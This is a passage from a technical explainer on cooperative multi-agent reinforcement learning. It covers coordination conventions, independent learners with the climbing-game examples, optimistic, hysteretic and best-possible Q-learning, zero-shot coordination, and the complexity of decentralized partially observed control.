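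So agents with a shared reward and full information can learn without communicating. But to act well without communicating, they also need either a single best joint action in each state or a rule for choosing among the best ones.

### Learning a convention from repeated play

When the designer can't or doesn't want to impose a rule, the agents may develop a convention by playing repeatedly. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the right is an example, because once everyone does it, nobody gains by switching.

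In Boutilier's learning method, each agent forms beliefs about how the others will act. In a simple version, each agent counts how often every other agent has chosen each action in the current state, starting each count at 1. It treats the proportions as probabilities, plays the action with the highest expected reward and breaks ties at random.

In the left/right game, both agents start out indifferent and match with probability 1/2. If they match on left, both expect left and keep playing it. If agent 1 plays left and agent 2 plays right, each switches to what the other did, so they mismatch again in the second round. By then, each has seen the other play left once and right once, so both are indifferent again and the process starts over. The probability that they still haven't matched after ten rounds is $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, and they mismatch in two rounds on average.

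The random tie-breaking is essential here. If agent 1 always broke ties toward left and agent 2 toward right, they would fail forever.

This method works surprisingly well for larger teams. Suppose ten agents must all choose the same action, left or right. If seven play left and three play right in the first round, every agent sees that most of the others played left, so all ten play left in the second. Only an even split prevents a match in the second round, because each agent then sees that most of the others played the opposite action, and switches. An even split has probability $252/1024$, or about 25%, so the team matches by the second round with probability 75% and by the tenth with probability above 99.9%. If the agents instead picked at random in every round, they would need 512 rounds on average to match for the first time.

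An unsettled convention also affects earlier decisions, because $Q^*$ assumes that the agents will act optimally from the next step on. Suppose a team can take a certain reward of 6 or enter a left/right game that gives 10 only if the agents choose the same side. Entering has the higher value under $Q^*$, but it is worth only 5 on average if the agents choose at random. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* addresses this by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the environment.

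For example, suppose the agents choose at random until they first match and then repeat that choice. The state now also records whether they have matched yet. If the team faces this decision at every step with $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the 6 is worth 60, and entering is worth 100 once they have matched. Before they have matched, the value $U$ of entering satisfies

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 0.9 \times 100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9\,U),$$

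which gives about 91. It is therefore worth entering, although the first attempt costs the team 1 on average compared with the certain reward. If only one step remains and they haven't matched yet, they should take the 6.

Repeated play can also lead to a bad convention. In Wang and Sandholm's three-agent game, suppose the agents happen to choose three different actions and receive 5. Any agent that switches alone lowers the reward to −20, so each keeps its action, and with every repetition each expects more firmly that the others will do the same.

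### Near-ties during learning

So far, the agents knew the exact values. While they are still learning, they have only estimates, which are rarely exactly tied. In the left/right game, agent 1 might have estimates of 1.01 for (left, left) and 0.99 for (right, right), while agent 2 has 0.98 and 1.02. Agent 1 then plays left, agent 2 plays right, and they get a reward of 0. The lexicographic convention doesn't help, because neither agent's estimates are tied.

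Agents with the same initial values, step sizes and data avoid this, because their tables stay identical. With the same tie-breaking rule, they always agree on which joint action is best, even when they are wrong. But if one agent misses a single reward, the tables can differ. Wang and Sandholm consider a harder case, in which all agents have the same expected reward but each receives it with its own random noise. The agents' estimates then approach the same values without ever becoming equal.

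Agents could treat values within, say, 0.05 of the maximum as tied. In the example above, both would see a tie and choose (left, left). But with a fixed tolerance, agents can still disagree when the true gap is close to it. If the gap is 0.05, one agent may estimate it as 0.049 and the other as 0.051, so only the first would see a tie.

A tolerance that shrinks more slowly than the estimation error solves this in the long run. The error becomes much smaller than the tolerance, so true ties stay within it, and the tolerance goes to zero, so real gaps eventually exceed it. For example, let the tolerance be $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the least-visited entry. After 10,000 visits the tolerance is 0.1, while the average of 10,000 rewards with a standard deviation of 1 has an error of about 0.01. However, a real gap of 0.02 stays within the tolerance until $n$ reaches 6.25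 million. Until then, the agents may choose the slightly worse joint action, which lowers their reward only a little as long as they all choose the same one.

### Optimal adaptive learning

Wang and Sandholm's algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, combines a shrinking tolerance with a way to learn a convention. Each agent observes the state and all actions, and does the following:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from experience and computes joint values from them.
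2. In each state, it marks every joint action whose value is within the tolerance of the maximum. It then replaces the real values with a virtual game that pays 1 for marked joint actions and 0 for all others.
3. It takes a random sample of $k$ of the last $m$ joint actions played in this state and works out which of its own actions does best in the virtual game against the others' sampled actions.
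4. Usually it plays one of these best responses, chosen at random. If the others' actions are the same throughout the sample and fit a marked joint action, and the sample itself contains a marked joint action, the agent instead repeats its part of the most recent one.
5. It also explores, with a probability that declines toward zero but slowly enough that the team tries every joint action in every state infinitely often.

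In the three-agent game, the virtual game gives a reward of 1 if all three agents choose the same action and 0 otherwise. This removes the trap at 5. If the agents choose three different actions, each gets 0 whatever it does alone, so all its actions are equally good responses and it picks one at random. The agents then keep changing actions until they reach a marked joint action. In any virtual game, the agents can get from any joint action to a marked one in at most $N$ switches, each made by a single agent and each a best response.

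The exception in step 4 keeps agents from leaving an optimal joint action once they have reached it. Suppose a virtual game for two agents assigns 0 to (right, left) and 1 to the other three joint actions. At (left, right), either agent could switch alone and still get 1, but if both switch at once, they get 0 at (right, left). Agents that choose at random among equally good responses would sometimes both switch, while agents that repeat their last successful choice stay at (left, right).

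Wang and Sandholm prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal joint policy with probability 1 in any game with finitely many states and actions in which all agents have the same expected reward. The tolerance must shrink slowly enough, and the memory must be long compared with the sample, $m \ge k(N+2)$. With three agents and a sample of two, each agent must remember at least the last ten joint actions in every state. The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and every agent still needs a table over all joint actions. If the designer can fix an ordering in advance, steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary, because the lexicographic convention picks a joint action once all agents have marked the correct ones.

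*Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) gives a later guarantee for agents that respond to what the others last did in the current state. In one version, one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its action and picks each option with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where $Q$ is the estimated value of the resulting joint action and the temperature $\tau$ controls the randomness. The agents come close to the optimal joint policy, with a bounded error.

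This method keeps the real values, so penalties can make it very slow. In the three-agent game with known values and $\tau = 1$, the agents spend about 99% of their time on optimal joint actions in the long run. But if they start with three different actions, the agent reconsidering its action switches with probability about $2e^{-25}$, so they need about 36 billion revisions on average to leave that joint action. With $\tau = 5$ they need about 75, but they then spend only 57% of their time on optimal joint actions in the long run.

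### Agents that trained separately

Agents that learn a convention together can't rely on it with new partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) studies this problem with a game where two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Suppose nine levers pay 1 and a tenth pays 0.9. A pair that trains together will usually settle on one of the nine, but two strangers who each pick one of the nine have only a 1/9 chance of matching. They do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out. The Other-Play algorithm finds such choices by training each agent to do well with a partner whose interchangeable options are randomly relabeled. This can still leave several equally good policies, so *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a common tie-breaking function.

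*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the problem is in Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which each agent sees only part of the kitchen. On six layouts, agents trained by self-play (with copies of themselves) averaged 145 to 195 with their own training partners, but only −81 to 40 with agents from other training runs. Chirra and colleagues also had coding agents (language models that write and test programs) write the policies. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 138 to 214 with partners from the same run and 137 to 211 with partners from other runs. The runs couldn't communicate, but they all used the same language model, which may tend to produce the same natural choices. That can't be the whole explanation, because programs by different companies' models were also compatible.

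They also tested conventions fixed beforehand. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, human players often agree in advance on how to interpret hints. Coding agents given a written description of these conventions wrote programs that played better with a bot that follows the conventions than earlier methods for coordinating with strangers did. When paired with each other, however, the programs scored lower than the strongest of those methods.

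## Learning from a shared reward when agents see only their own actions

Parallel Q-learning requires every agent to observe all the others' actions, which is often unrealistic. A robot, for example, would have to recognize its teammates' actions from sensor readings. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) therefore studies independent learners, which observe the state, their own action and the shared reward. The combined size of their Q-tables also grows only linearly with the number of agents.

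### The environment as one agent sees it

An independent learner treats its teammates as part of the environment. Let $a_{-i}$ be the actions of all agents except agent $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ their policies. If agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, it arrives in $s'$ with probability

$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}} P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\,\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s).$$

The agent's expected reward is an average of the same kind. The environment's probabilities $P$ stay fixed, but $\pi_{-i}$ changes whenever a teammate learns. Suppose a heavy box moves only if two robots push it at the same time. Early in training, robot 2 pushes 20% of the time, so robot 1's push moves the box 20% of the time. Later, robot 2 pushes 90% of the time, so the same push in the same state moves the box 90% of the time.

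The convergence proof for Q-learning requires fixed transition probabilities and rewards, so it doesn't apply when all the agents learn at once. If the teammates kept their policies fixed, even random ones, agent $i$ would face an ordinary Markov decision process and Q-learning would find its best reply to them. As Lee and colleagues note, the problem also stops being Markovian when the teammates learn, because their next actions depend on what they have learned so far, which the current state doesn't include.

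Methods that adjust a policy directly have the same difficulty. According to *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025), an agent's estimate of how to improve its policy is biased when its teammates' policies change, and the agent can't work out the bias without information about those policies.

Stored experience makes this worse. Most modern agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. If half of robot 1's buffer comes from the early period and half from the later one, the robot will estimate that pushing works 55% of the time, which was never true. Jiang and colleagues describe one remedy, called fingerprints, which adds the training iteration and the exploration rate to the state so that the agent can tell old experience from new.

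Sharing experience between agents can also hurt performance. *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained six charging stations with independent Q-learning, copied 15% of each station's experience into the others' buffers and added a reward for balancing the load. Both additions worked badly with independent updates. The copied experience probably did so because it reflected conditions that the receiving station didn't face.

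### The climbing game

Even with one state and no randomness, independent learners can miss the best joint action. Claus and Boutilier introduced the climbing game to show this. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the reward in the table:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

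The best joint action is (a, a). But early in training, agent 2 explores and plays all three actions about equally often. The average rewards of agent 1's actions are then

$$\text{a: } \frac{11-30+0}{3}=-6.33,\qquad \text{b: } \frac{-30+7+6}{3}=-5.67,\qquad \text{c: } \frac{0+0+5}{3}=1.67.$$

Agent 1 therefore abandons action a, its part of the best joint action, and prefers c. Agent 2 also prefers c, for the same reason. Action a would become agent 1's best choice only if agent 2 played it more than 61% of the time (splitting the rest evenly between b and c), but agent 2 has no reason to do so while agent 1 avoids a.

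The agents move away from (c, c). While agent 2 plays c, agent 1 learns that b gives 6 instead of 5 and switches. Agent 2 then learns that b gives 7 instead of 6 and also switches. They stop at (b, b) because an agent that tries a on its own gets −30. To reach the reward of 11, both would have to switch to a at the same time, and do so often enough to outweigh the penalties.

Claus and Boutilier prove that both independent and joint-action learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games with a shared reward, if their learning rates shrink suitably and they keep trying every action but explore less over time. Both (a, a) and (b, b) are equilibria, so the theorem allows either outcome. Convergence may also take very long, since each step toward an equilibrium depends on exploration, which becomes rarer.

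### Does seeing the joint actions help?

Claus and Boutilier compared the two kinds of learner directly on an easier game. Two agents choose between two actions, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. All agents were more likely to choose actions they estimated to be better, and their choices became less random over time. Both kinds learned to match over 50 interactions, with the joint-action learners only slightly ahead on average across 100 trials. Because this game has no penalties and no second-best equilibrium, the comparison measures how fast agents settle on a convention, not whether they can avoid a trap like the one in the climbing game.

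Seeing the joint actions helped so little because of how the joint-action learners chose their own actions. Each one learned a value for every joint action, but then averaged these values over its partner's past play:

$$EV(a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}\Pr(a_j),$$

where $\Pr(a_j)$ is the proportion of the time that agent $j$ has played $a_j$. In the climbing game, even a learner with a perfect table computes −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 if its partner has played at random. These are the same values that an independent learner gets by averaging its rewards.

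If the agent instead values each action by the best joint action that includes it, a is worth 11, b 7 and c 5, so the agent plays a. Parallel Q-learning chooses actions this way, and it reaches the optimum here if both agents do the same. The small difference in the experiment is therefore not evidence that joint actions contain little useful information.

Valuing each action only by its best possible outcome isn't enough when several joint actions are best. Claus and Boutilier tested this method in the penalty game, where (a, a) and (c, c) both give 10, (b, b) gives 2, and (a, c) and (c, a) give a penalty. Agents that used it to explore did badly because a and c looked equally good. When Claus and Boutilier weighted the best outcome by the estimated probability that the partner would choose the matching action, or mixed it equally with the action's average outcome, the agents reached a reward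 of 10 every time.

### Five causes of failure

Matignon and colleagues distinguish five reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate. Several of them can occur in the same run.

| Problem | Cause | How it appears in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-selection | Several joint actions are best, but their parts don't fit together | Each agent's choice looks optimal, but the team's reward is low |
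| Non-stationarity | The teammates are learning too | Value estimates keep drifting although the environment hasn't changed |
| Stochasticity | Rewards or transitions are random | Agents mistake luck for good teamwork, or bad luck for a teammate's error |
| Alter-exploration | A teammate's random action spoils the result | Agents learn a good policy and then lose it again |
| Shadowed equilibrium | A mismatch near the best joint action costs more than one near a worse joint action | Agents repeatedly settle on a safe or second-best joint action |

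In the climbing game, the equilibrium (a, a) is shadowed by (c, c), because an agent that deviates alone from (a, a) can get −30, while one that deviates alone from (c, c) gets at least 0.

Alter-exploration gets worse as the team grows. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, at least one of them explores with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ten agents, that probability is 65%, so most rewards include the effect of somebody's random action. To keep it at 10%, each agent could explore only about 1% of the time.

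The agents can explore less over time, but the results then depend heavily on the schedule. Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary independent Q-learning on the penalty game with a penalty of −100 and multiplied the exploration temperature by a constant factor after every round. With a factor of 0.9, the agents never found an optimal joint action. They found one in 62% of trials with 0.99, in 97% with 0.997, and in only 73% with 0.998. A designer who tried only one schedule could easily misjudge the method.

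Ordinary independent Q-learning still works in some large problems. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 actuators that push an object toward a goal. After 300 trials, the agents needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, which takes at least three steps if no action fails, and their policies remained unstable. Only about 16 actuators touch or border the object at a time, so only a small part of the team must coordinate at once. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tested independent Q-learning without any coordination mechanism. The algorithm's behavior fell into distinct phases as the conditions varied, and the study attributes these phases to non-stationarity.

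### Optimistic learning

If low rewards come mainly from teammates' exploration or mistakes, an agent can ignore them. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed distributed Q-learning, also known as optimistic Q-learning, which only ever raises its estimates:

$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow \max\left\{Q_i(s,a_i),\; r+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(s',b)\right\}.$$

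The estimates start at or below the lowest possible value. In a deterministic environment, each one then rises to the value of the best joint action that includes $a_i$,

$$Q_i(s,a_i)\to\max_{a_{-i}}Q^*(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

as long as the team keeps trying every joint action. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates rise to 11, 7 and 5 and agent 2's to 11, 7 and 6, so both play a. Teammates' exploration can't spoil these estimates, because a low reward never changes them.

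To handle ties, a second rule lets an agent change its policy in a state only when another action's estimate becomes strictly higher than that of its current choice. In the left/right game, when the agents first match, say on left, both see the improvement at the same time and adopt left. If they later match on right, the estimate for right only equals that for left, so neither changes. The shared reward thus lets them settle on the same convention without seeing each other's actions. With both rules, the algorithm provably finds an optimal joint policy in any deterministic problem with a shared reward and fully observed states.

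Randomness in the environment removes this guarantee. Suppose (b, b) in the climbing game gives 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of 7. The average is still 7, so (a, a) is still best. But after a single reward of 14 at (b, b), the agents' estimates for b stay at 14, above the 11 for a, however long they train. In experiments by Matignon and colleagues, the agents ended up choosing (a, a) in 100% of trials in the original game but only 7% with the random reward.

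### Hysteretic and lenient learning

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lets estimates fall, but more slowly than they rise. With the target $y=r+\gamma\max_b Q_i(s',b)$, the update is

$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i)+\begin{cases}\alpha\,[y-Q_i(s,a_i)] & \text{if } y\ge Q_i(s,a_i),\\ \beta\,[y-Q_i(s,a_i)] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \alpha>\beta.$$

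With $\beta=\alpha$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\beta=0$ estimates never fall. Matignon and colleagues used $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$ on the climbing game. Against a random partner, each estimate settles around the value at which upward and downward changes balance. For action a, this means $0.1(11-q)=0.01(q+30)+0.01q$, which gives $q=6.67$. The table shows agent 1's estimates under all three rules:

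| Agent 1's action | Ordinary Q-learning | Hysteretic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | 6.67 | 11 |
| b | −5.67 | 4.76 | 7 |
| c | 1.67 | 4.17 | 5 |

The hysteretic learner prefers a without entirely ignoring low rewards, but it can still overestimate random rewards. If both agents play b and receive 14 or 0, the estimate for b settles around 12.7 instead of the average of 7. Agents that settle on (b, b) may therefore stay there.

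Lenient learners become less optimistic over time. At first, when its teammates are still choosing badly, an agent ignores most low rewards for an action. It ignores fewer of them each time it takes that action. For example, it might initially learn only from the best of every five rewards. With a random partner in the climbing game, these best rewards average 9.4 for a, 6.7 for b and 4.3 for c, so the agent would favor a. As it becomes less lenient, its estimates move toward the true averages under its teammates' newer, better policies. The designer has to choose how fast both leniency and exploration decline. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their experiments because they found this too difficult.

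They did test recursive FMQ, which adjusts its optimism according to how often an action gives its highest observed reward. It calculates an action's value as $F\,Q_{\max}+(1-F)\,Q$, where $F$ is this frequency, $Q_{\max}$ is the highest observed reward and $Q$ is the ordinary average. For agents that keep playing (b, b) with the random reward, this gives $0.5\times14+0.5\times7=10.5$, which is less than the 11 they get if they keep playing (a, a). Recursive FMQ works only in games with one state.

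| Method | Original climbing game | (b, b) gives 14 or 0 | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Each percentage is the share of 500 trials that ended with (a, a) as the agents' preferred joint action. Matignon and colleagues tuned each method separately and gave ordinary Q-learning only 1,000 rounds per trial and the others 3,000 to 5,000, so the 16% may understate how well ordinary Q-learning can perform. Hysteretic learning is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, and its advantage shrinks in harder problems. In a two-step game with a random reward and a penalty of −100 for mismatching, it found the best policy in 39% of trials, while optimistic learning never did.

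### Taking turns

Agents can also avoid non-stationarity by learning one at a time. In MA2QL, covered in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, one agent runs Q-learning while the others keep their policies fixed. The learning agent therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process and converges to a best response to those policies, and then the next agent learns. The team's value never falls, because each agent improves the same objective, and the process ends at a Nash equilibrium.

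This equilibrium may not be the best one. If the agents in the climbing game start at (c, c), taking turns leads them to (b, c) and then to (b, b), where they get stuck. The guarantee also requires each agent to collect new experience at every turn. The neural-network version reuses old experience so that it needs less new experience, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015), all agents learn in parallel but hold their policies fixed during long phases. At the end of a phase, an agent whose policy isn't a best reply changes it only with a certain probability. Like random tie-breaking, this inertia keeps agents from always switching at the same time and so mismatching forever. The method converges to an equilibrium in all shared-reward problems with finitely many states and actions, and in some with separate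 rewards.

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) extends this idea to find the best joint policy even in random environments. Each agent compares its current policy's estimated value with those of recent phases. If the current policy looks best, the agent rarely changes it. Otherwise, it experiments more often. In the long run, the team uses optimal joint policies almost all the time. But the search can be very slow. With two agents, three actions each and ten states, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, deterministic joint policies, and agents that experiment uniformly may have to try a large share of them.

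### Ideal and best possible transitions

Jiang and Lu (2022), in *I2Q*, remove the teammates' changing policies from the problem. They imagine that whenever agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, the others respond with the actions that are best for the team,

$$\pi_{-i}^*(s,a_i)=\arg\max_{a_{-i}}Q^*(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The resulting transition probabilities, called ideal, don't change as the real teammates learn. If every agent runs Q-learning on its ideal transitions and there is only one optimal joint policy, the agents converge to that policy.

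The agents don't know these ideal responses, but in a deterministic environment they can infer them from states alone. Each agent learns the value of moving from $s$ to $s'$, whatever actions caused the move:

$$Q^{ss}(s,s')=r(s,s')+\gamma\max_{s''}Q^{ss}(s',s''),$$

where $s''$ ranges over the states that can follow $s'$. All agents observe the same states and rewards, so they learn the same function. For each of its own actions, an agent then looks up the next states it has seen after that action and assumes that the best one will follow. In the climbing game with a separate end state for each outcome, action a has led to end states worth 11, −30 and 0, so the agent values a at 11. In large problems, a neural network predicts the next state, and its training rewards both a high value and similarity to states that the agent has actually observed.

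Jiang and Lu break ties by adding a small random reward to each transition. These rewards stay fixed during training and lower the value of the team's policy by at most a tolerance the designer chooses. All agents need the same random rewards, so someone must give them the rewards or a common random seed beforehand.

In random environments, I2Q can mistake the luckiest next state for the result of good teamwork. Jiang and Lu bound the resulting error by

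$$\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\max_{s,a_i}\frac{1-p}{1-\gamma p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of reaching the assumed next state when the teammates respond ideally. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, values lie between 0 and 10. The bound is 0.92 if $p$ is always 0.99, but 9.1 if $p$ can be as low as 0.5, which hardly rules anything out.

I2Q outperformed independent Q-learning on randomly generated games with three to six stages, using 100 games for each length. Independent Q-learning failed to converge to the optimal policies, and its results varied widely. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar idea, in which each agent predicts a range of possible next states and learns from the one with the highest value.

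Best possible Q-learning (BQL), which Jiang and Lu (2025), in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, designed for random environments as well, averages over the environment's randomness before it takes a maximum over the teammates' behavior:

$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow\max\left\{Q_i(s,a_i),\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde P_i}\left[r+\gamma\max_b Q_i(s',b)\right]\right\}.$$

Here $\tilde P_i$ is one of the transition probabilities that agent $i$ could face, depending on what the others do. Suppose agent 2 plays b for a long period in the climbing game with the random reward. Agent 1 averages the rewards of 14 and 0 to get 7 for action b. In another period agent 2 plays a, and agent 1 gets 11 for action a. Agent 1 now takes the maximum of 11 and 7, so it correctly chooses a.

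Jiang and Lu prove that BQL converges to the optimal joint policy in both deterministic and random environments if only one optimal joint policy exists and the agents sample all the possible transition probabilities. To calculate the averages correctly, an agent must keep its experience separate for each period in which its teammates behaved differently. The neural-network version keeps all experience in one buffer and relies on the changing mix there, so it only approximates the method in the proof.

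Agents that see only their own actions need smaller tables, but the search for good joint actions is just as large. Optimistic learning, I2Q and BQL can find the best value an action can achieve only if the right combination of the others' actions occurs during training.

### Improving policies in small steps

DPO and TVPO, two methods in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, improve the agents' policies directly. Both build on independent PPO, in which each agent separately runs a standard single-agent policy method, and add a guarantee that the team's value never falls.

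Changing all policies at once can be harmful even if each change looks good on its own. In the left/right game, suppose agent 1 chooses left with probability 0.6 and agent 2 with probability 0.4, so they match 48% of the time. Agent 1's best reply is to always choose right, and agent 2's is to always choose left. If both switch to their best replies, they never match. But if they only shift their probabilities of choosing left to 0.55 and 0.45, they match 49.5% of the time.

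DPO limits the size of these changes by finding a lower bound on the team's improvement that splits into one term per agent:

$$J(\boldsymbol\pi)-J(\boldsymbol\pi^{\text{old}})\ge\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\frac{1}{N}L_i(\pi_i)-M\sqrt{D_i}-C D_i\right].$$

$L_i$ is the improvement that agent $i$ expects if the others keep their old policies. $D_i$ measures how far its new policy is from its old one (the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence over all states), and $M$ and $C$ are constants. Each agent can maximize its own term without information from the others. Keeping the old policy makes the term zero, so its maximum is at least zero and the team's value can't fall.

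TVPO has each agent choose its next policy in every state by maximizing

$$\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,Q_i^{\boldsymbol\pi^t}(s,a_i)-\omega D_{\text{TV}}\left(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s),\pi_i^t(\cdot\mid s)\right),$$

where $\boldsymbol\pi^t$ is the current joint policy, $Q_i^{\boldsymbol\pi^t}$ is the value of agent $i$'s action when everyone otherwise follows it, and $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which for two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. With a large enough $\omega$, the team's value again never falls. In practice, both methods replace the large theoretical constants with smaller adaptive ones, because otherwise the policies would barely change. This weakens the guarantee.

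Steady improvement also doesn't ensure a good final policy. In the example above, small symmetric steps bring both probabilities toward 0.5, the coin-flip equilibrium. In the climbing game, agents at (b, b) stay there because any small move toward action a lowers their expected reward. Finding a decentralized policy method that converges to the optimal joint policy is an open problem, according to Jiang and colleagues.

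Part of the difficulty is exploration, since agents that explore separately must all find their parts of a good solution. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a problem with continuous actions in which each agent has to find its own good state. If the agents draw their actions from Gaussian distributions, which have a single peak, each agent finds this state with probability at most 0.45, independently of the others, so all ten agents in a team succeed with probability at most $0.45^{10}$, or about 0.03%. The paper proposes using diffusion models as policies instead. These can represent distributions with several peaks, so an agent can keep exploring several promising regions at once.

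## Acting on a shared reward when each agent sees part of the state

The methods for hidden actions still let every agent observe the full state. In a Dec-POMDP, agent $i$ receives only its own observation $o_i$ at each step and must choose its action based on its history $h_i$. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents*, give the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid as quickly as possible. The full state consists of both robots' positions, but each robot knows only its own, and its moves sometimes fail. If robot 1 fails to move, robot 2 can't see this and react, so each robot needs a policy that works well on average over everything that may have happened to the other.

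Both robots receive the same reward, but they can no longer act as parts of one learner. A central controller that received both positions at every step would face a single-agent problem, and could redirect robot 2 as soon as robot 1 got stuck. Robot 2 can't follow the controller's policy on its own, because that policy depends on an observation that robot 2 doesn't have. Separate agents can carry out only joint policies of the form

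$$\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf a\mid h_1,\dots,h_N)=\prod_{i=1}^N \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i),$$

and the best of these may be worth less than the controller's policy.

### Two private bits

A game with a single step is enough to show the loss. Agent 1 sees a random bit $x$ and agent 2 sees a random bit $y$. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Agent 1 then outputs a bit $a$ and agent 2 outputs a bit $b$. The team scores 1 if the outputs differ when both private bits are 1, or if they match in any of the other three cases. Otherwise it scores 0. (Physicists know this as the CHSH game.)

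If both agents saw both bits, the team would always score. Agent 2 could always output 0, and agent 1 could output 1 only when $x$ and $y$ are both 1. When each agent sees only its own bit, the best possible average is 3/4. The agents can reach it by always outputting 0, which fails only when both bits are 1.

To see why they can't do better, write $a_0$ and $a_1$ for agent 1's outputs when it sees 0 and 1, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ for agent 2's. A pair of policies that always scores would need

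$$a_0+b_0 \text{ even},\quad a_0+b_1 \text{ even},\quad a_1+b_0 \text{ even},\quad a_1+b_1 \text{ odd}.$$

Adding up the four sums counts each output twice, so the total is even. Succeeding in all four cases would require three even sums and one odd sum, which have an odd total, so at least one of the four equally likely cases must fail. Random outputs don't help, even with a common random seed, because they only average over deterministic policies that score at most 3/4.

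More training doesn't help either. The table of joint values has 16 entries, one for each combination of private bits and outputs, and both agents can learn all of them exactly. But when agent 1 sees a 1, it doesn't know whether agent 2 saw a 0 or a 1, so it can't tell which entries apply. The value of its output also depends on agent 2's policy. If agent 2 always outputs 0, both of agent 1's outputs score half the time. If agent 2 outputs its private bit, agent 1 always scores by outputting 0.

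A one-bit message would solve the problem. Agent 1 could send $x$ to agent 2 and output 0, and agent 2 could output 1 only when both bits are 1.

### The cost of finding the best policies

Finding the best separate policies is also much harder than solving the fully observed problem, even for a planner that knows all the transition probabilities and rewards. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, the online version of the paper that introduced the Dec-POMDP in 2000, compare three models:

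| Model | Complexity | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process, including a multi-agent one with an explicit table | P-complete | Polynomial time |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Probably no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Dec-POMDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete | Certainly no polynomial-time algorithm |

These results assume a fixed number of agents and fewer steps than states. For a multi-agent Markov decision process, "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of a table that lists every joint action, and this table grows exponentially with the number of agents. The Dec-POMDP is hard even with two agents, so its difficulty doesn't come from this growth.

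NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A joint policy can be exponentially long because it needs an action for every history. With two possible observations per step, an agent can face $2+4+\dots+1024=2{,}046$ histories over ten steps. If it has two actions, it has $2^{2046}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{616}$. In a fully observed problem with 1,000 states, a planner only has to work backward through a table of the states, once for each of the ten steps.

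An NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NEXP. Some problems in NEXP provably take more than polynomial time, so an NEXP-complete problem does too, whether or not P equals NP. Bernstein and colleagues add that an exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For example, an algorithm that takes $2^{2^n}$ steps needs about 4 billion steps for $n=5$ and $2\times10^{19}$ for $n=6$.

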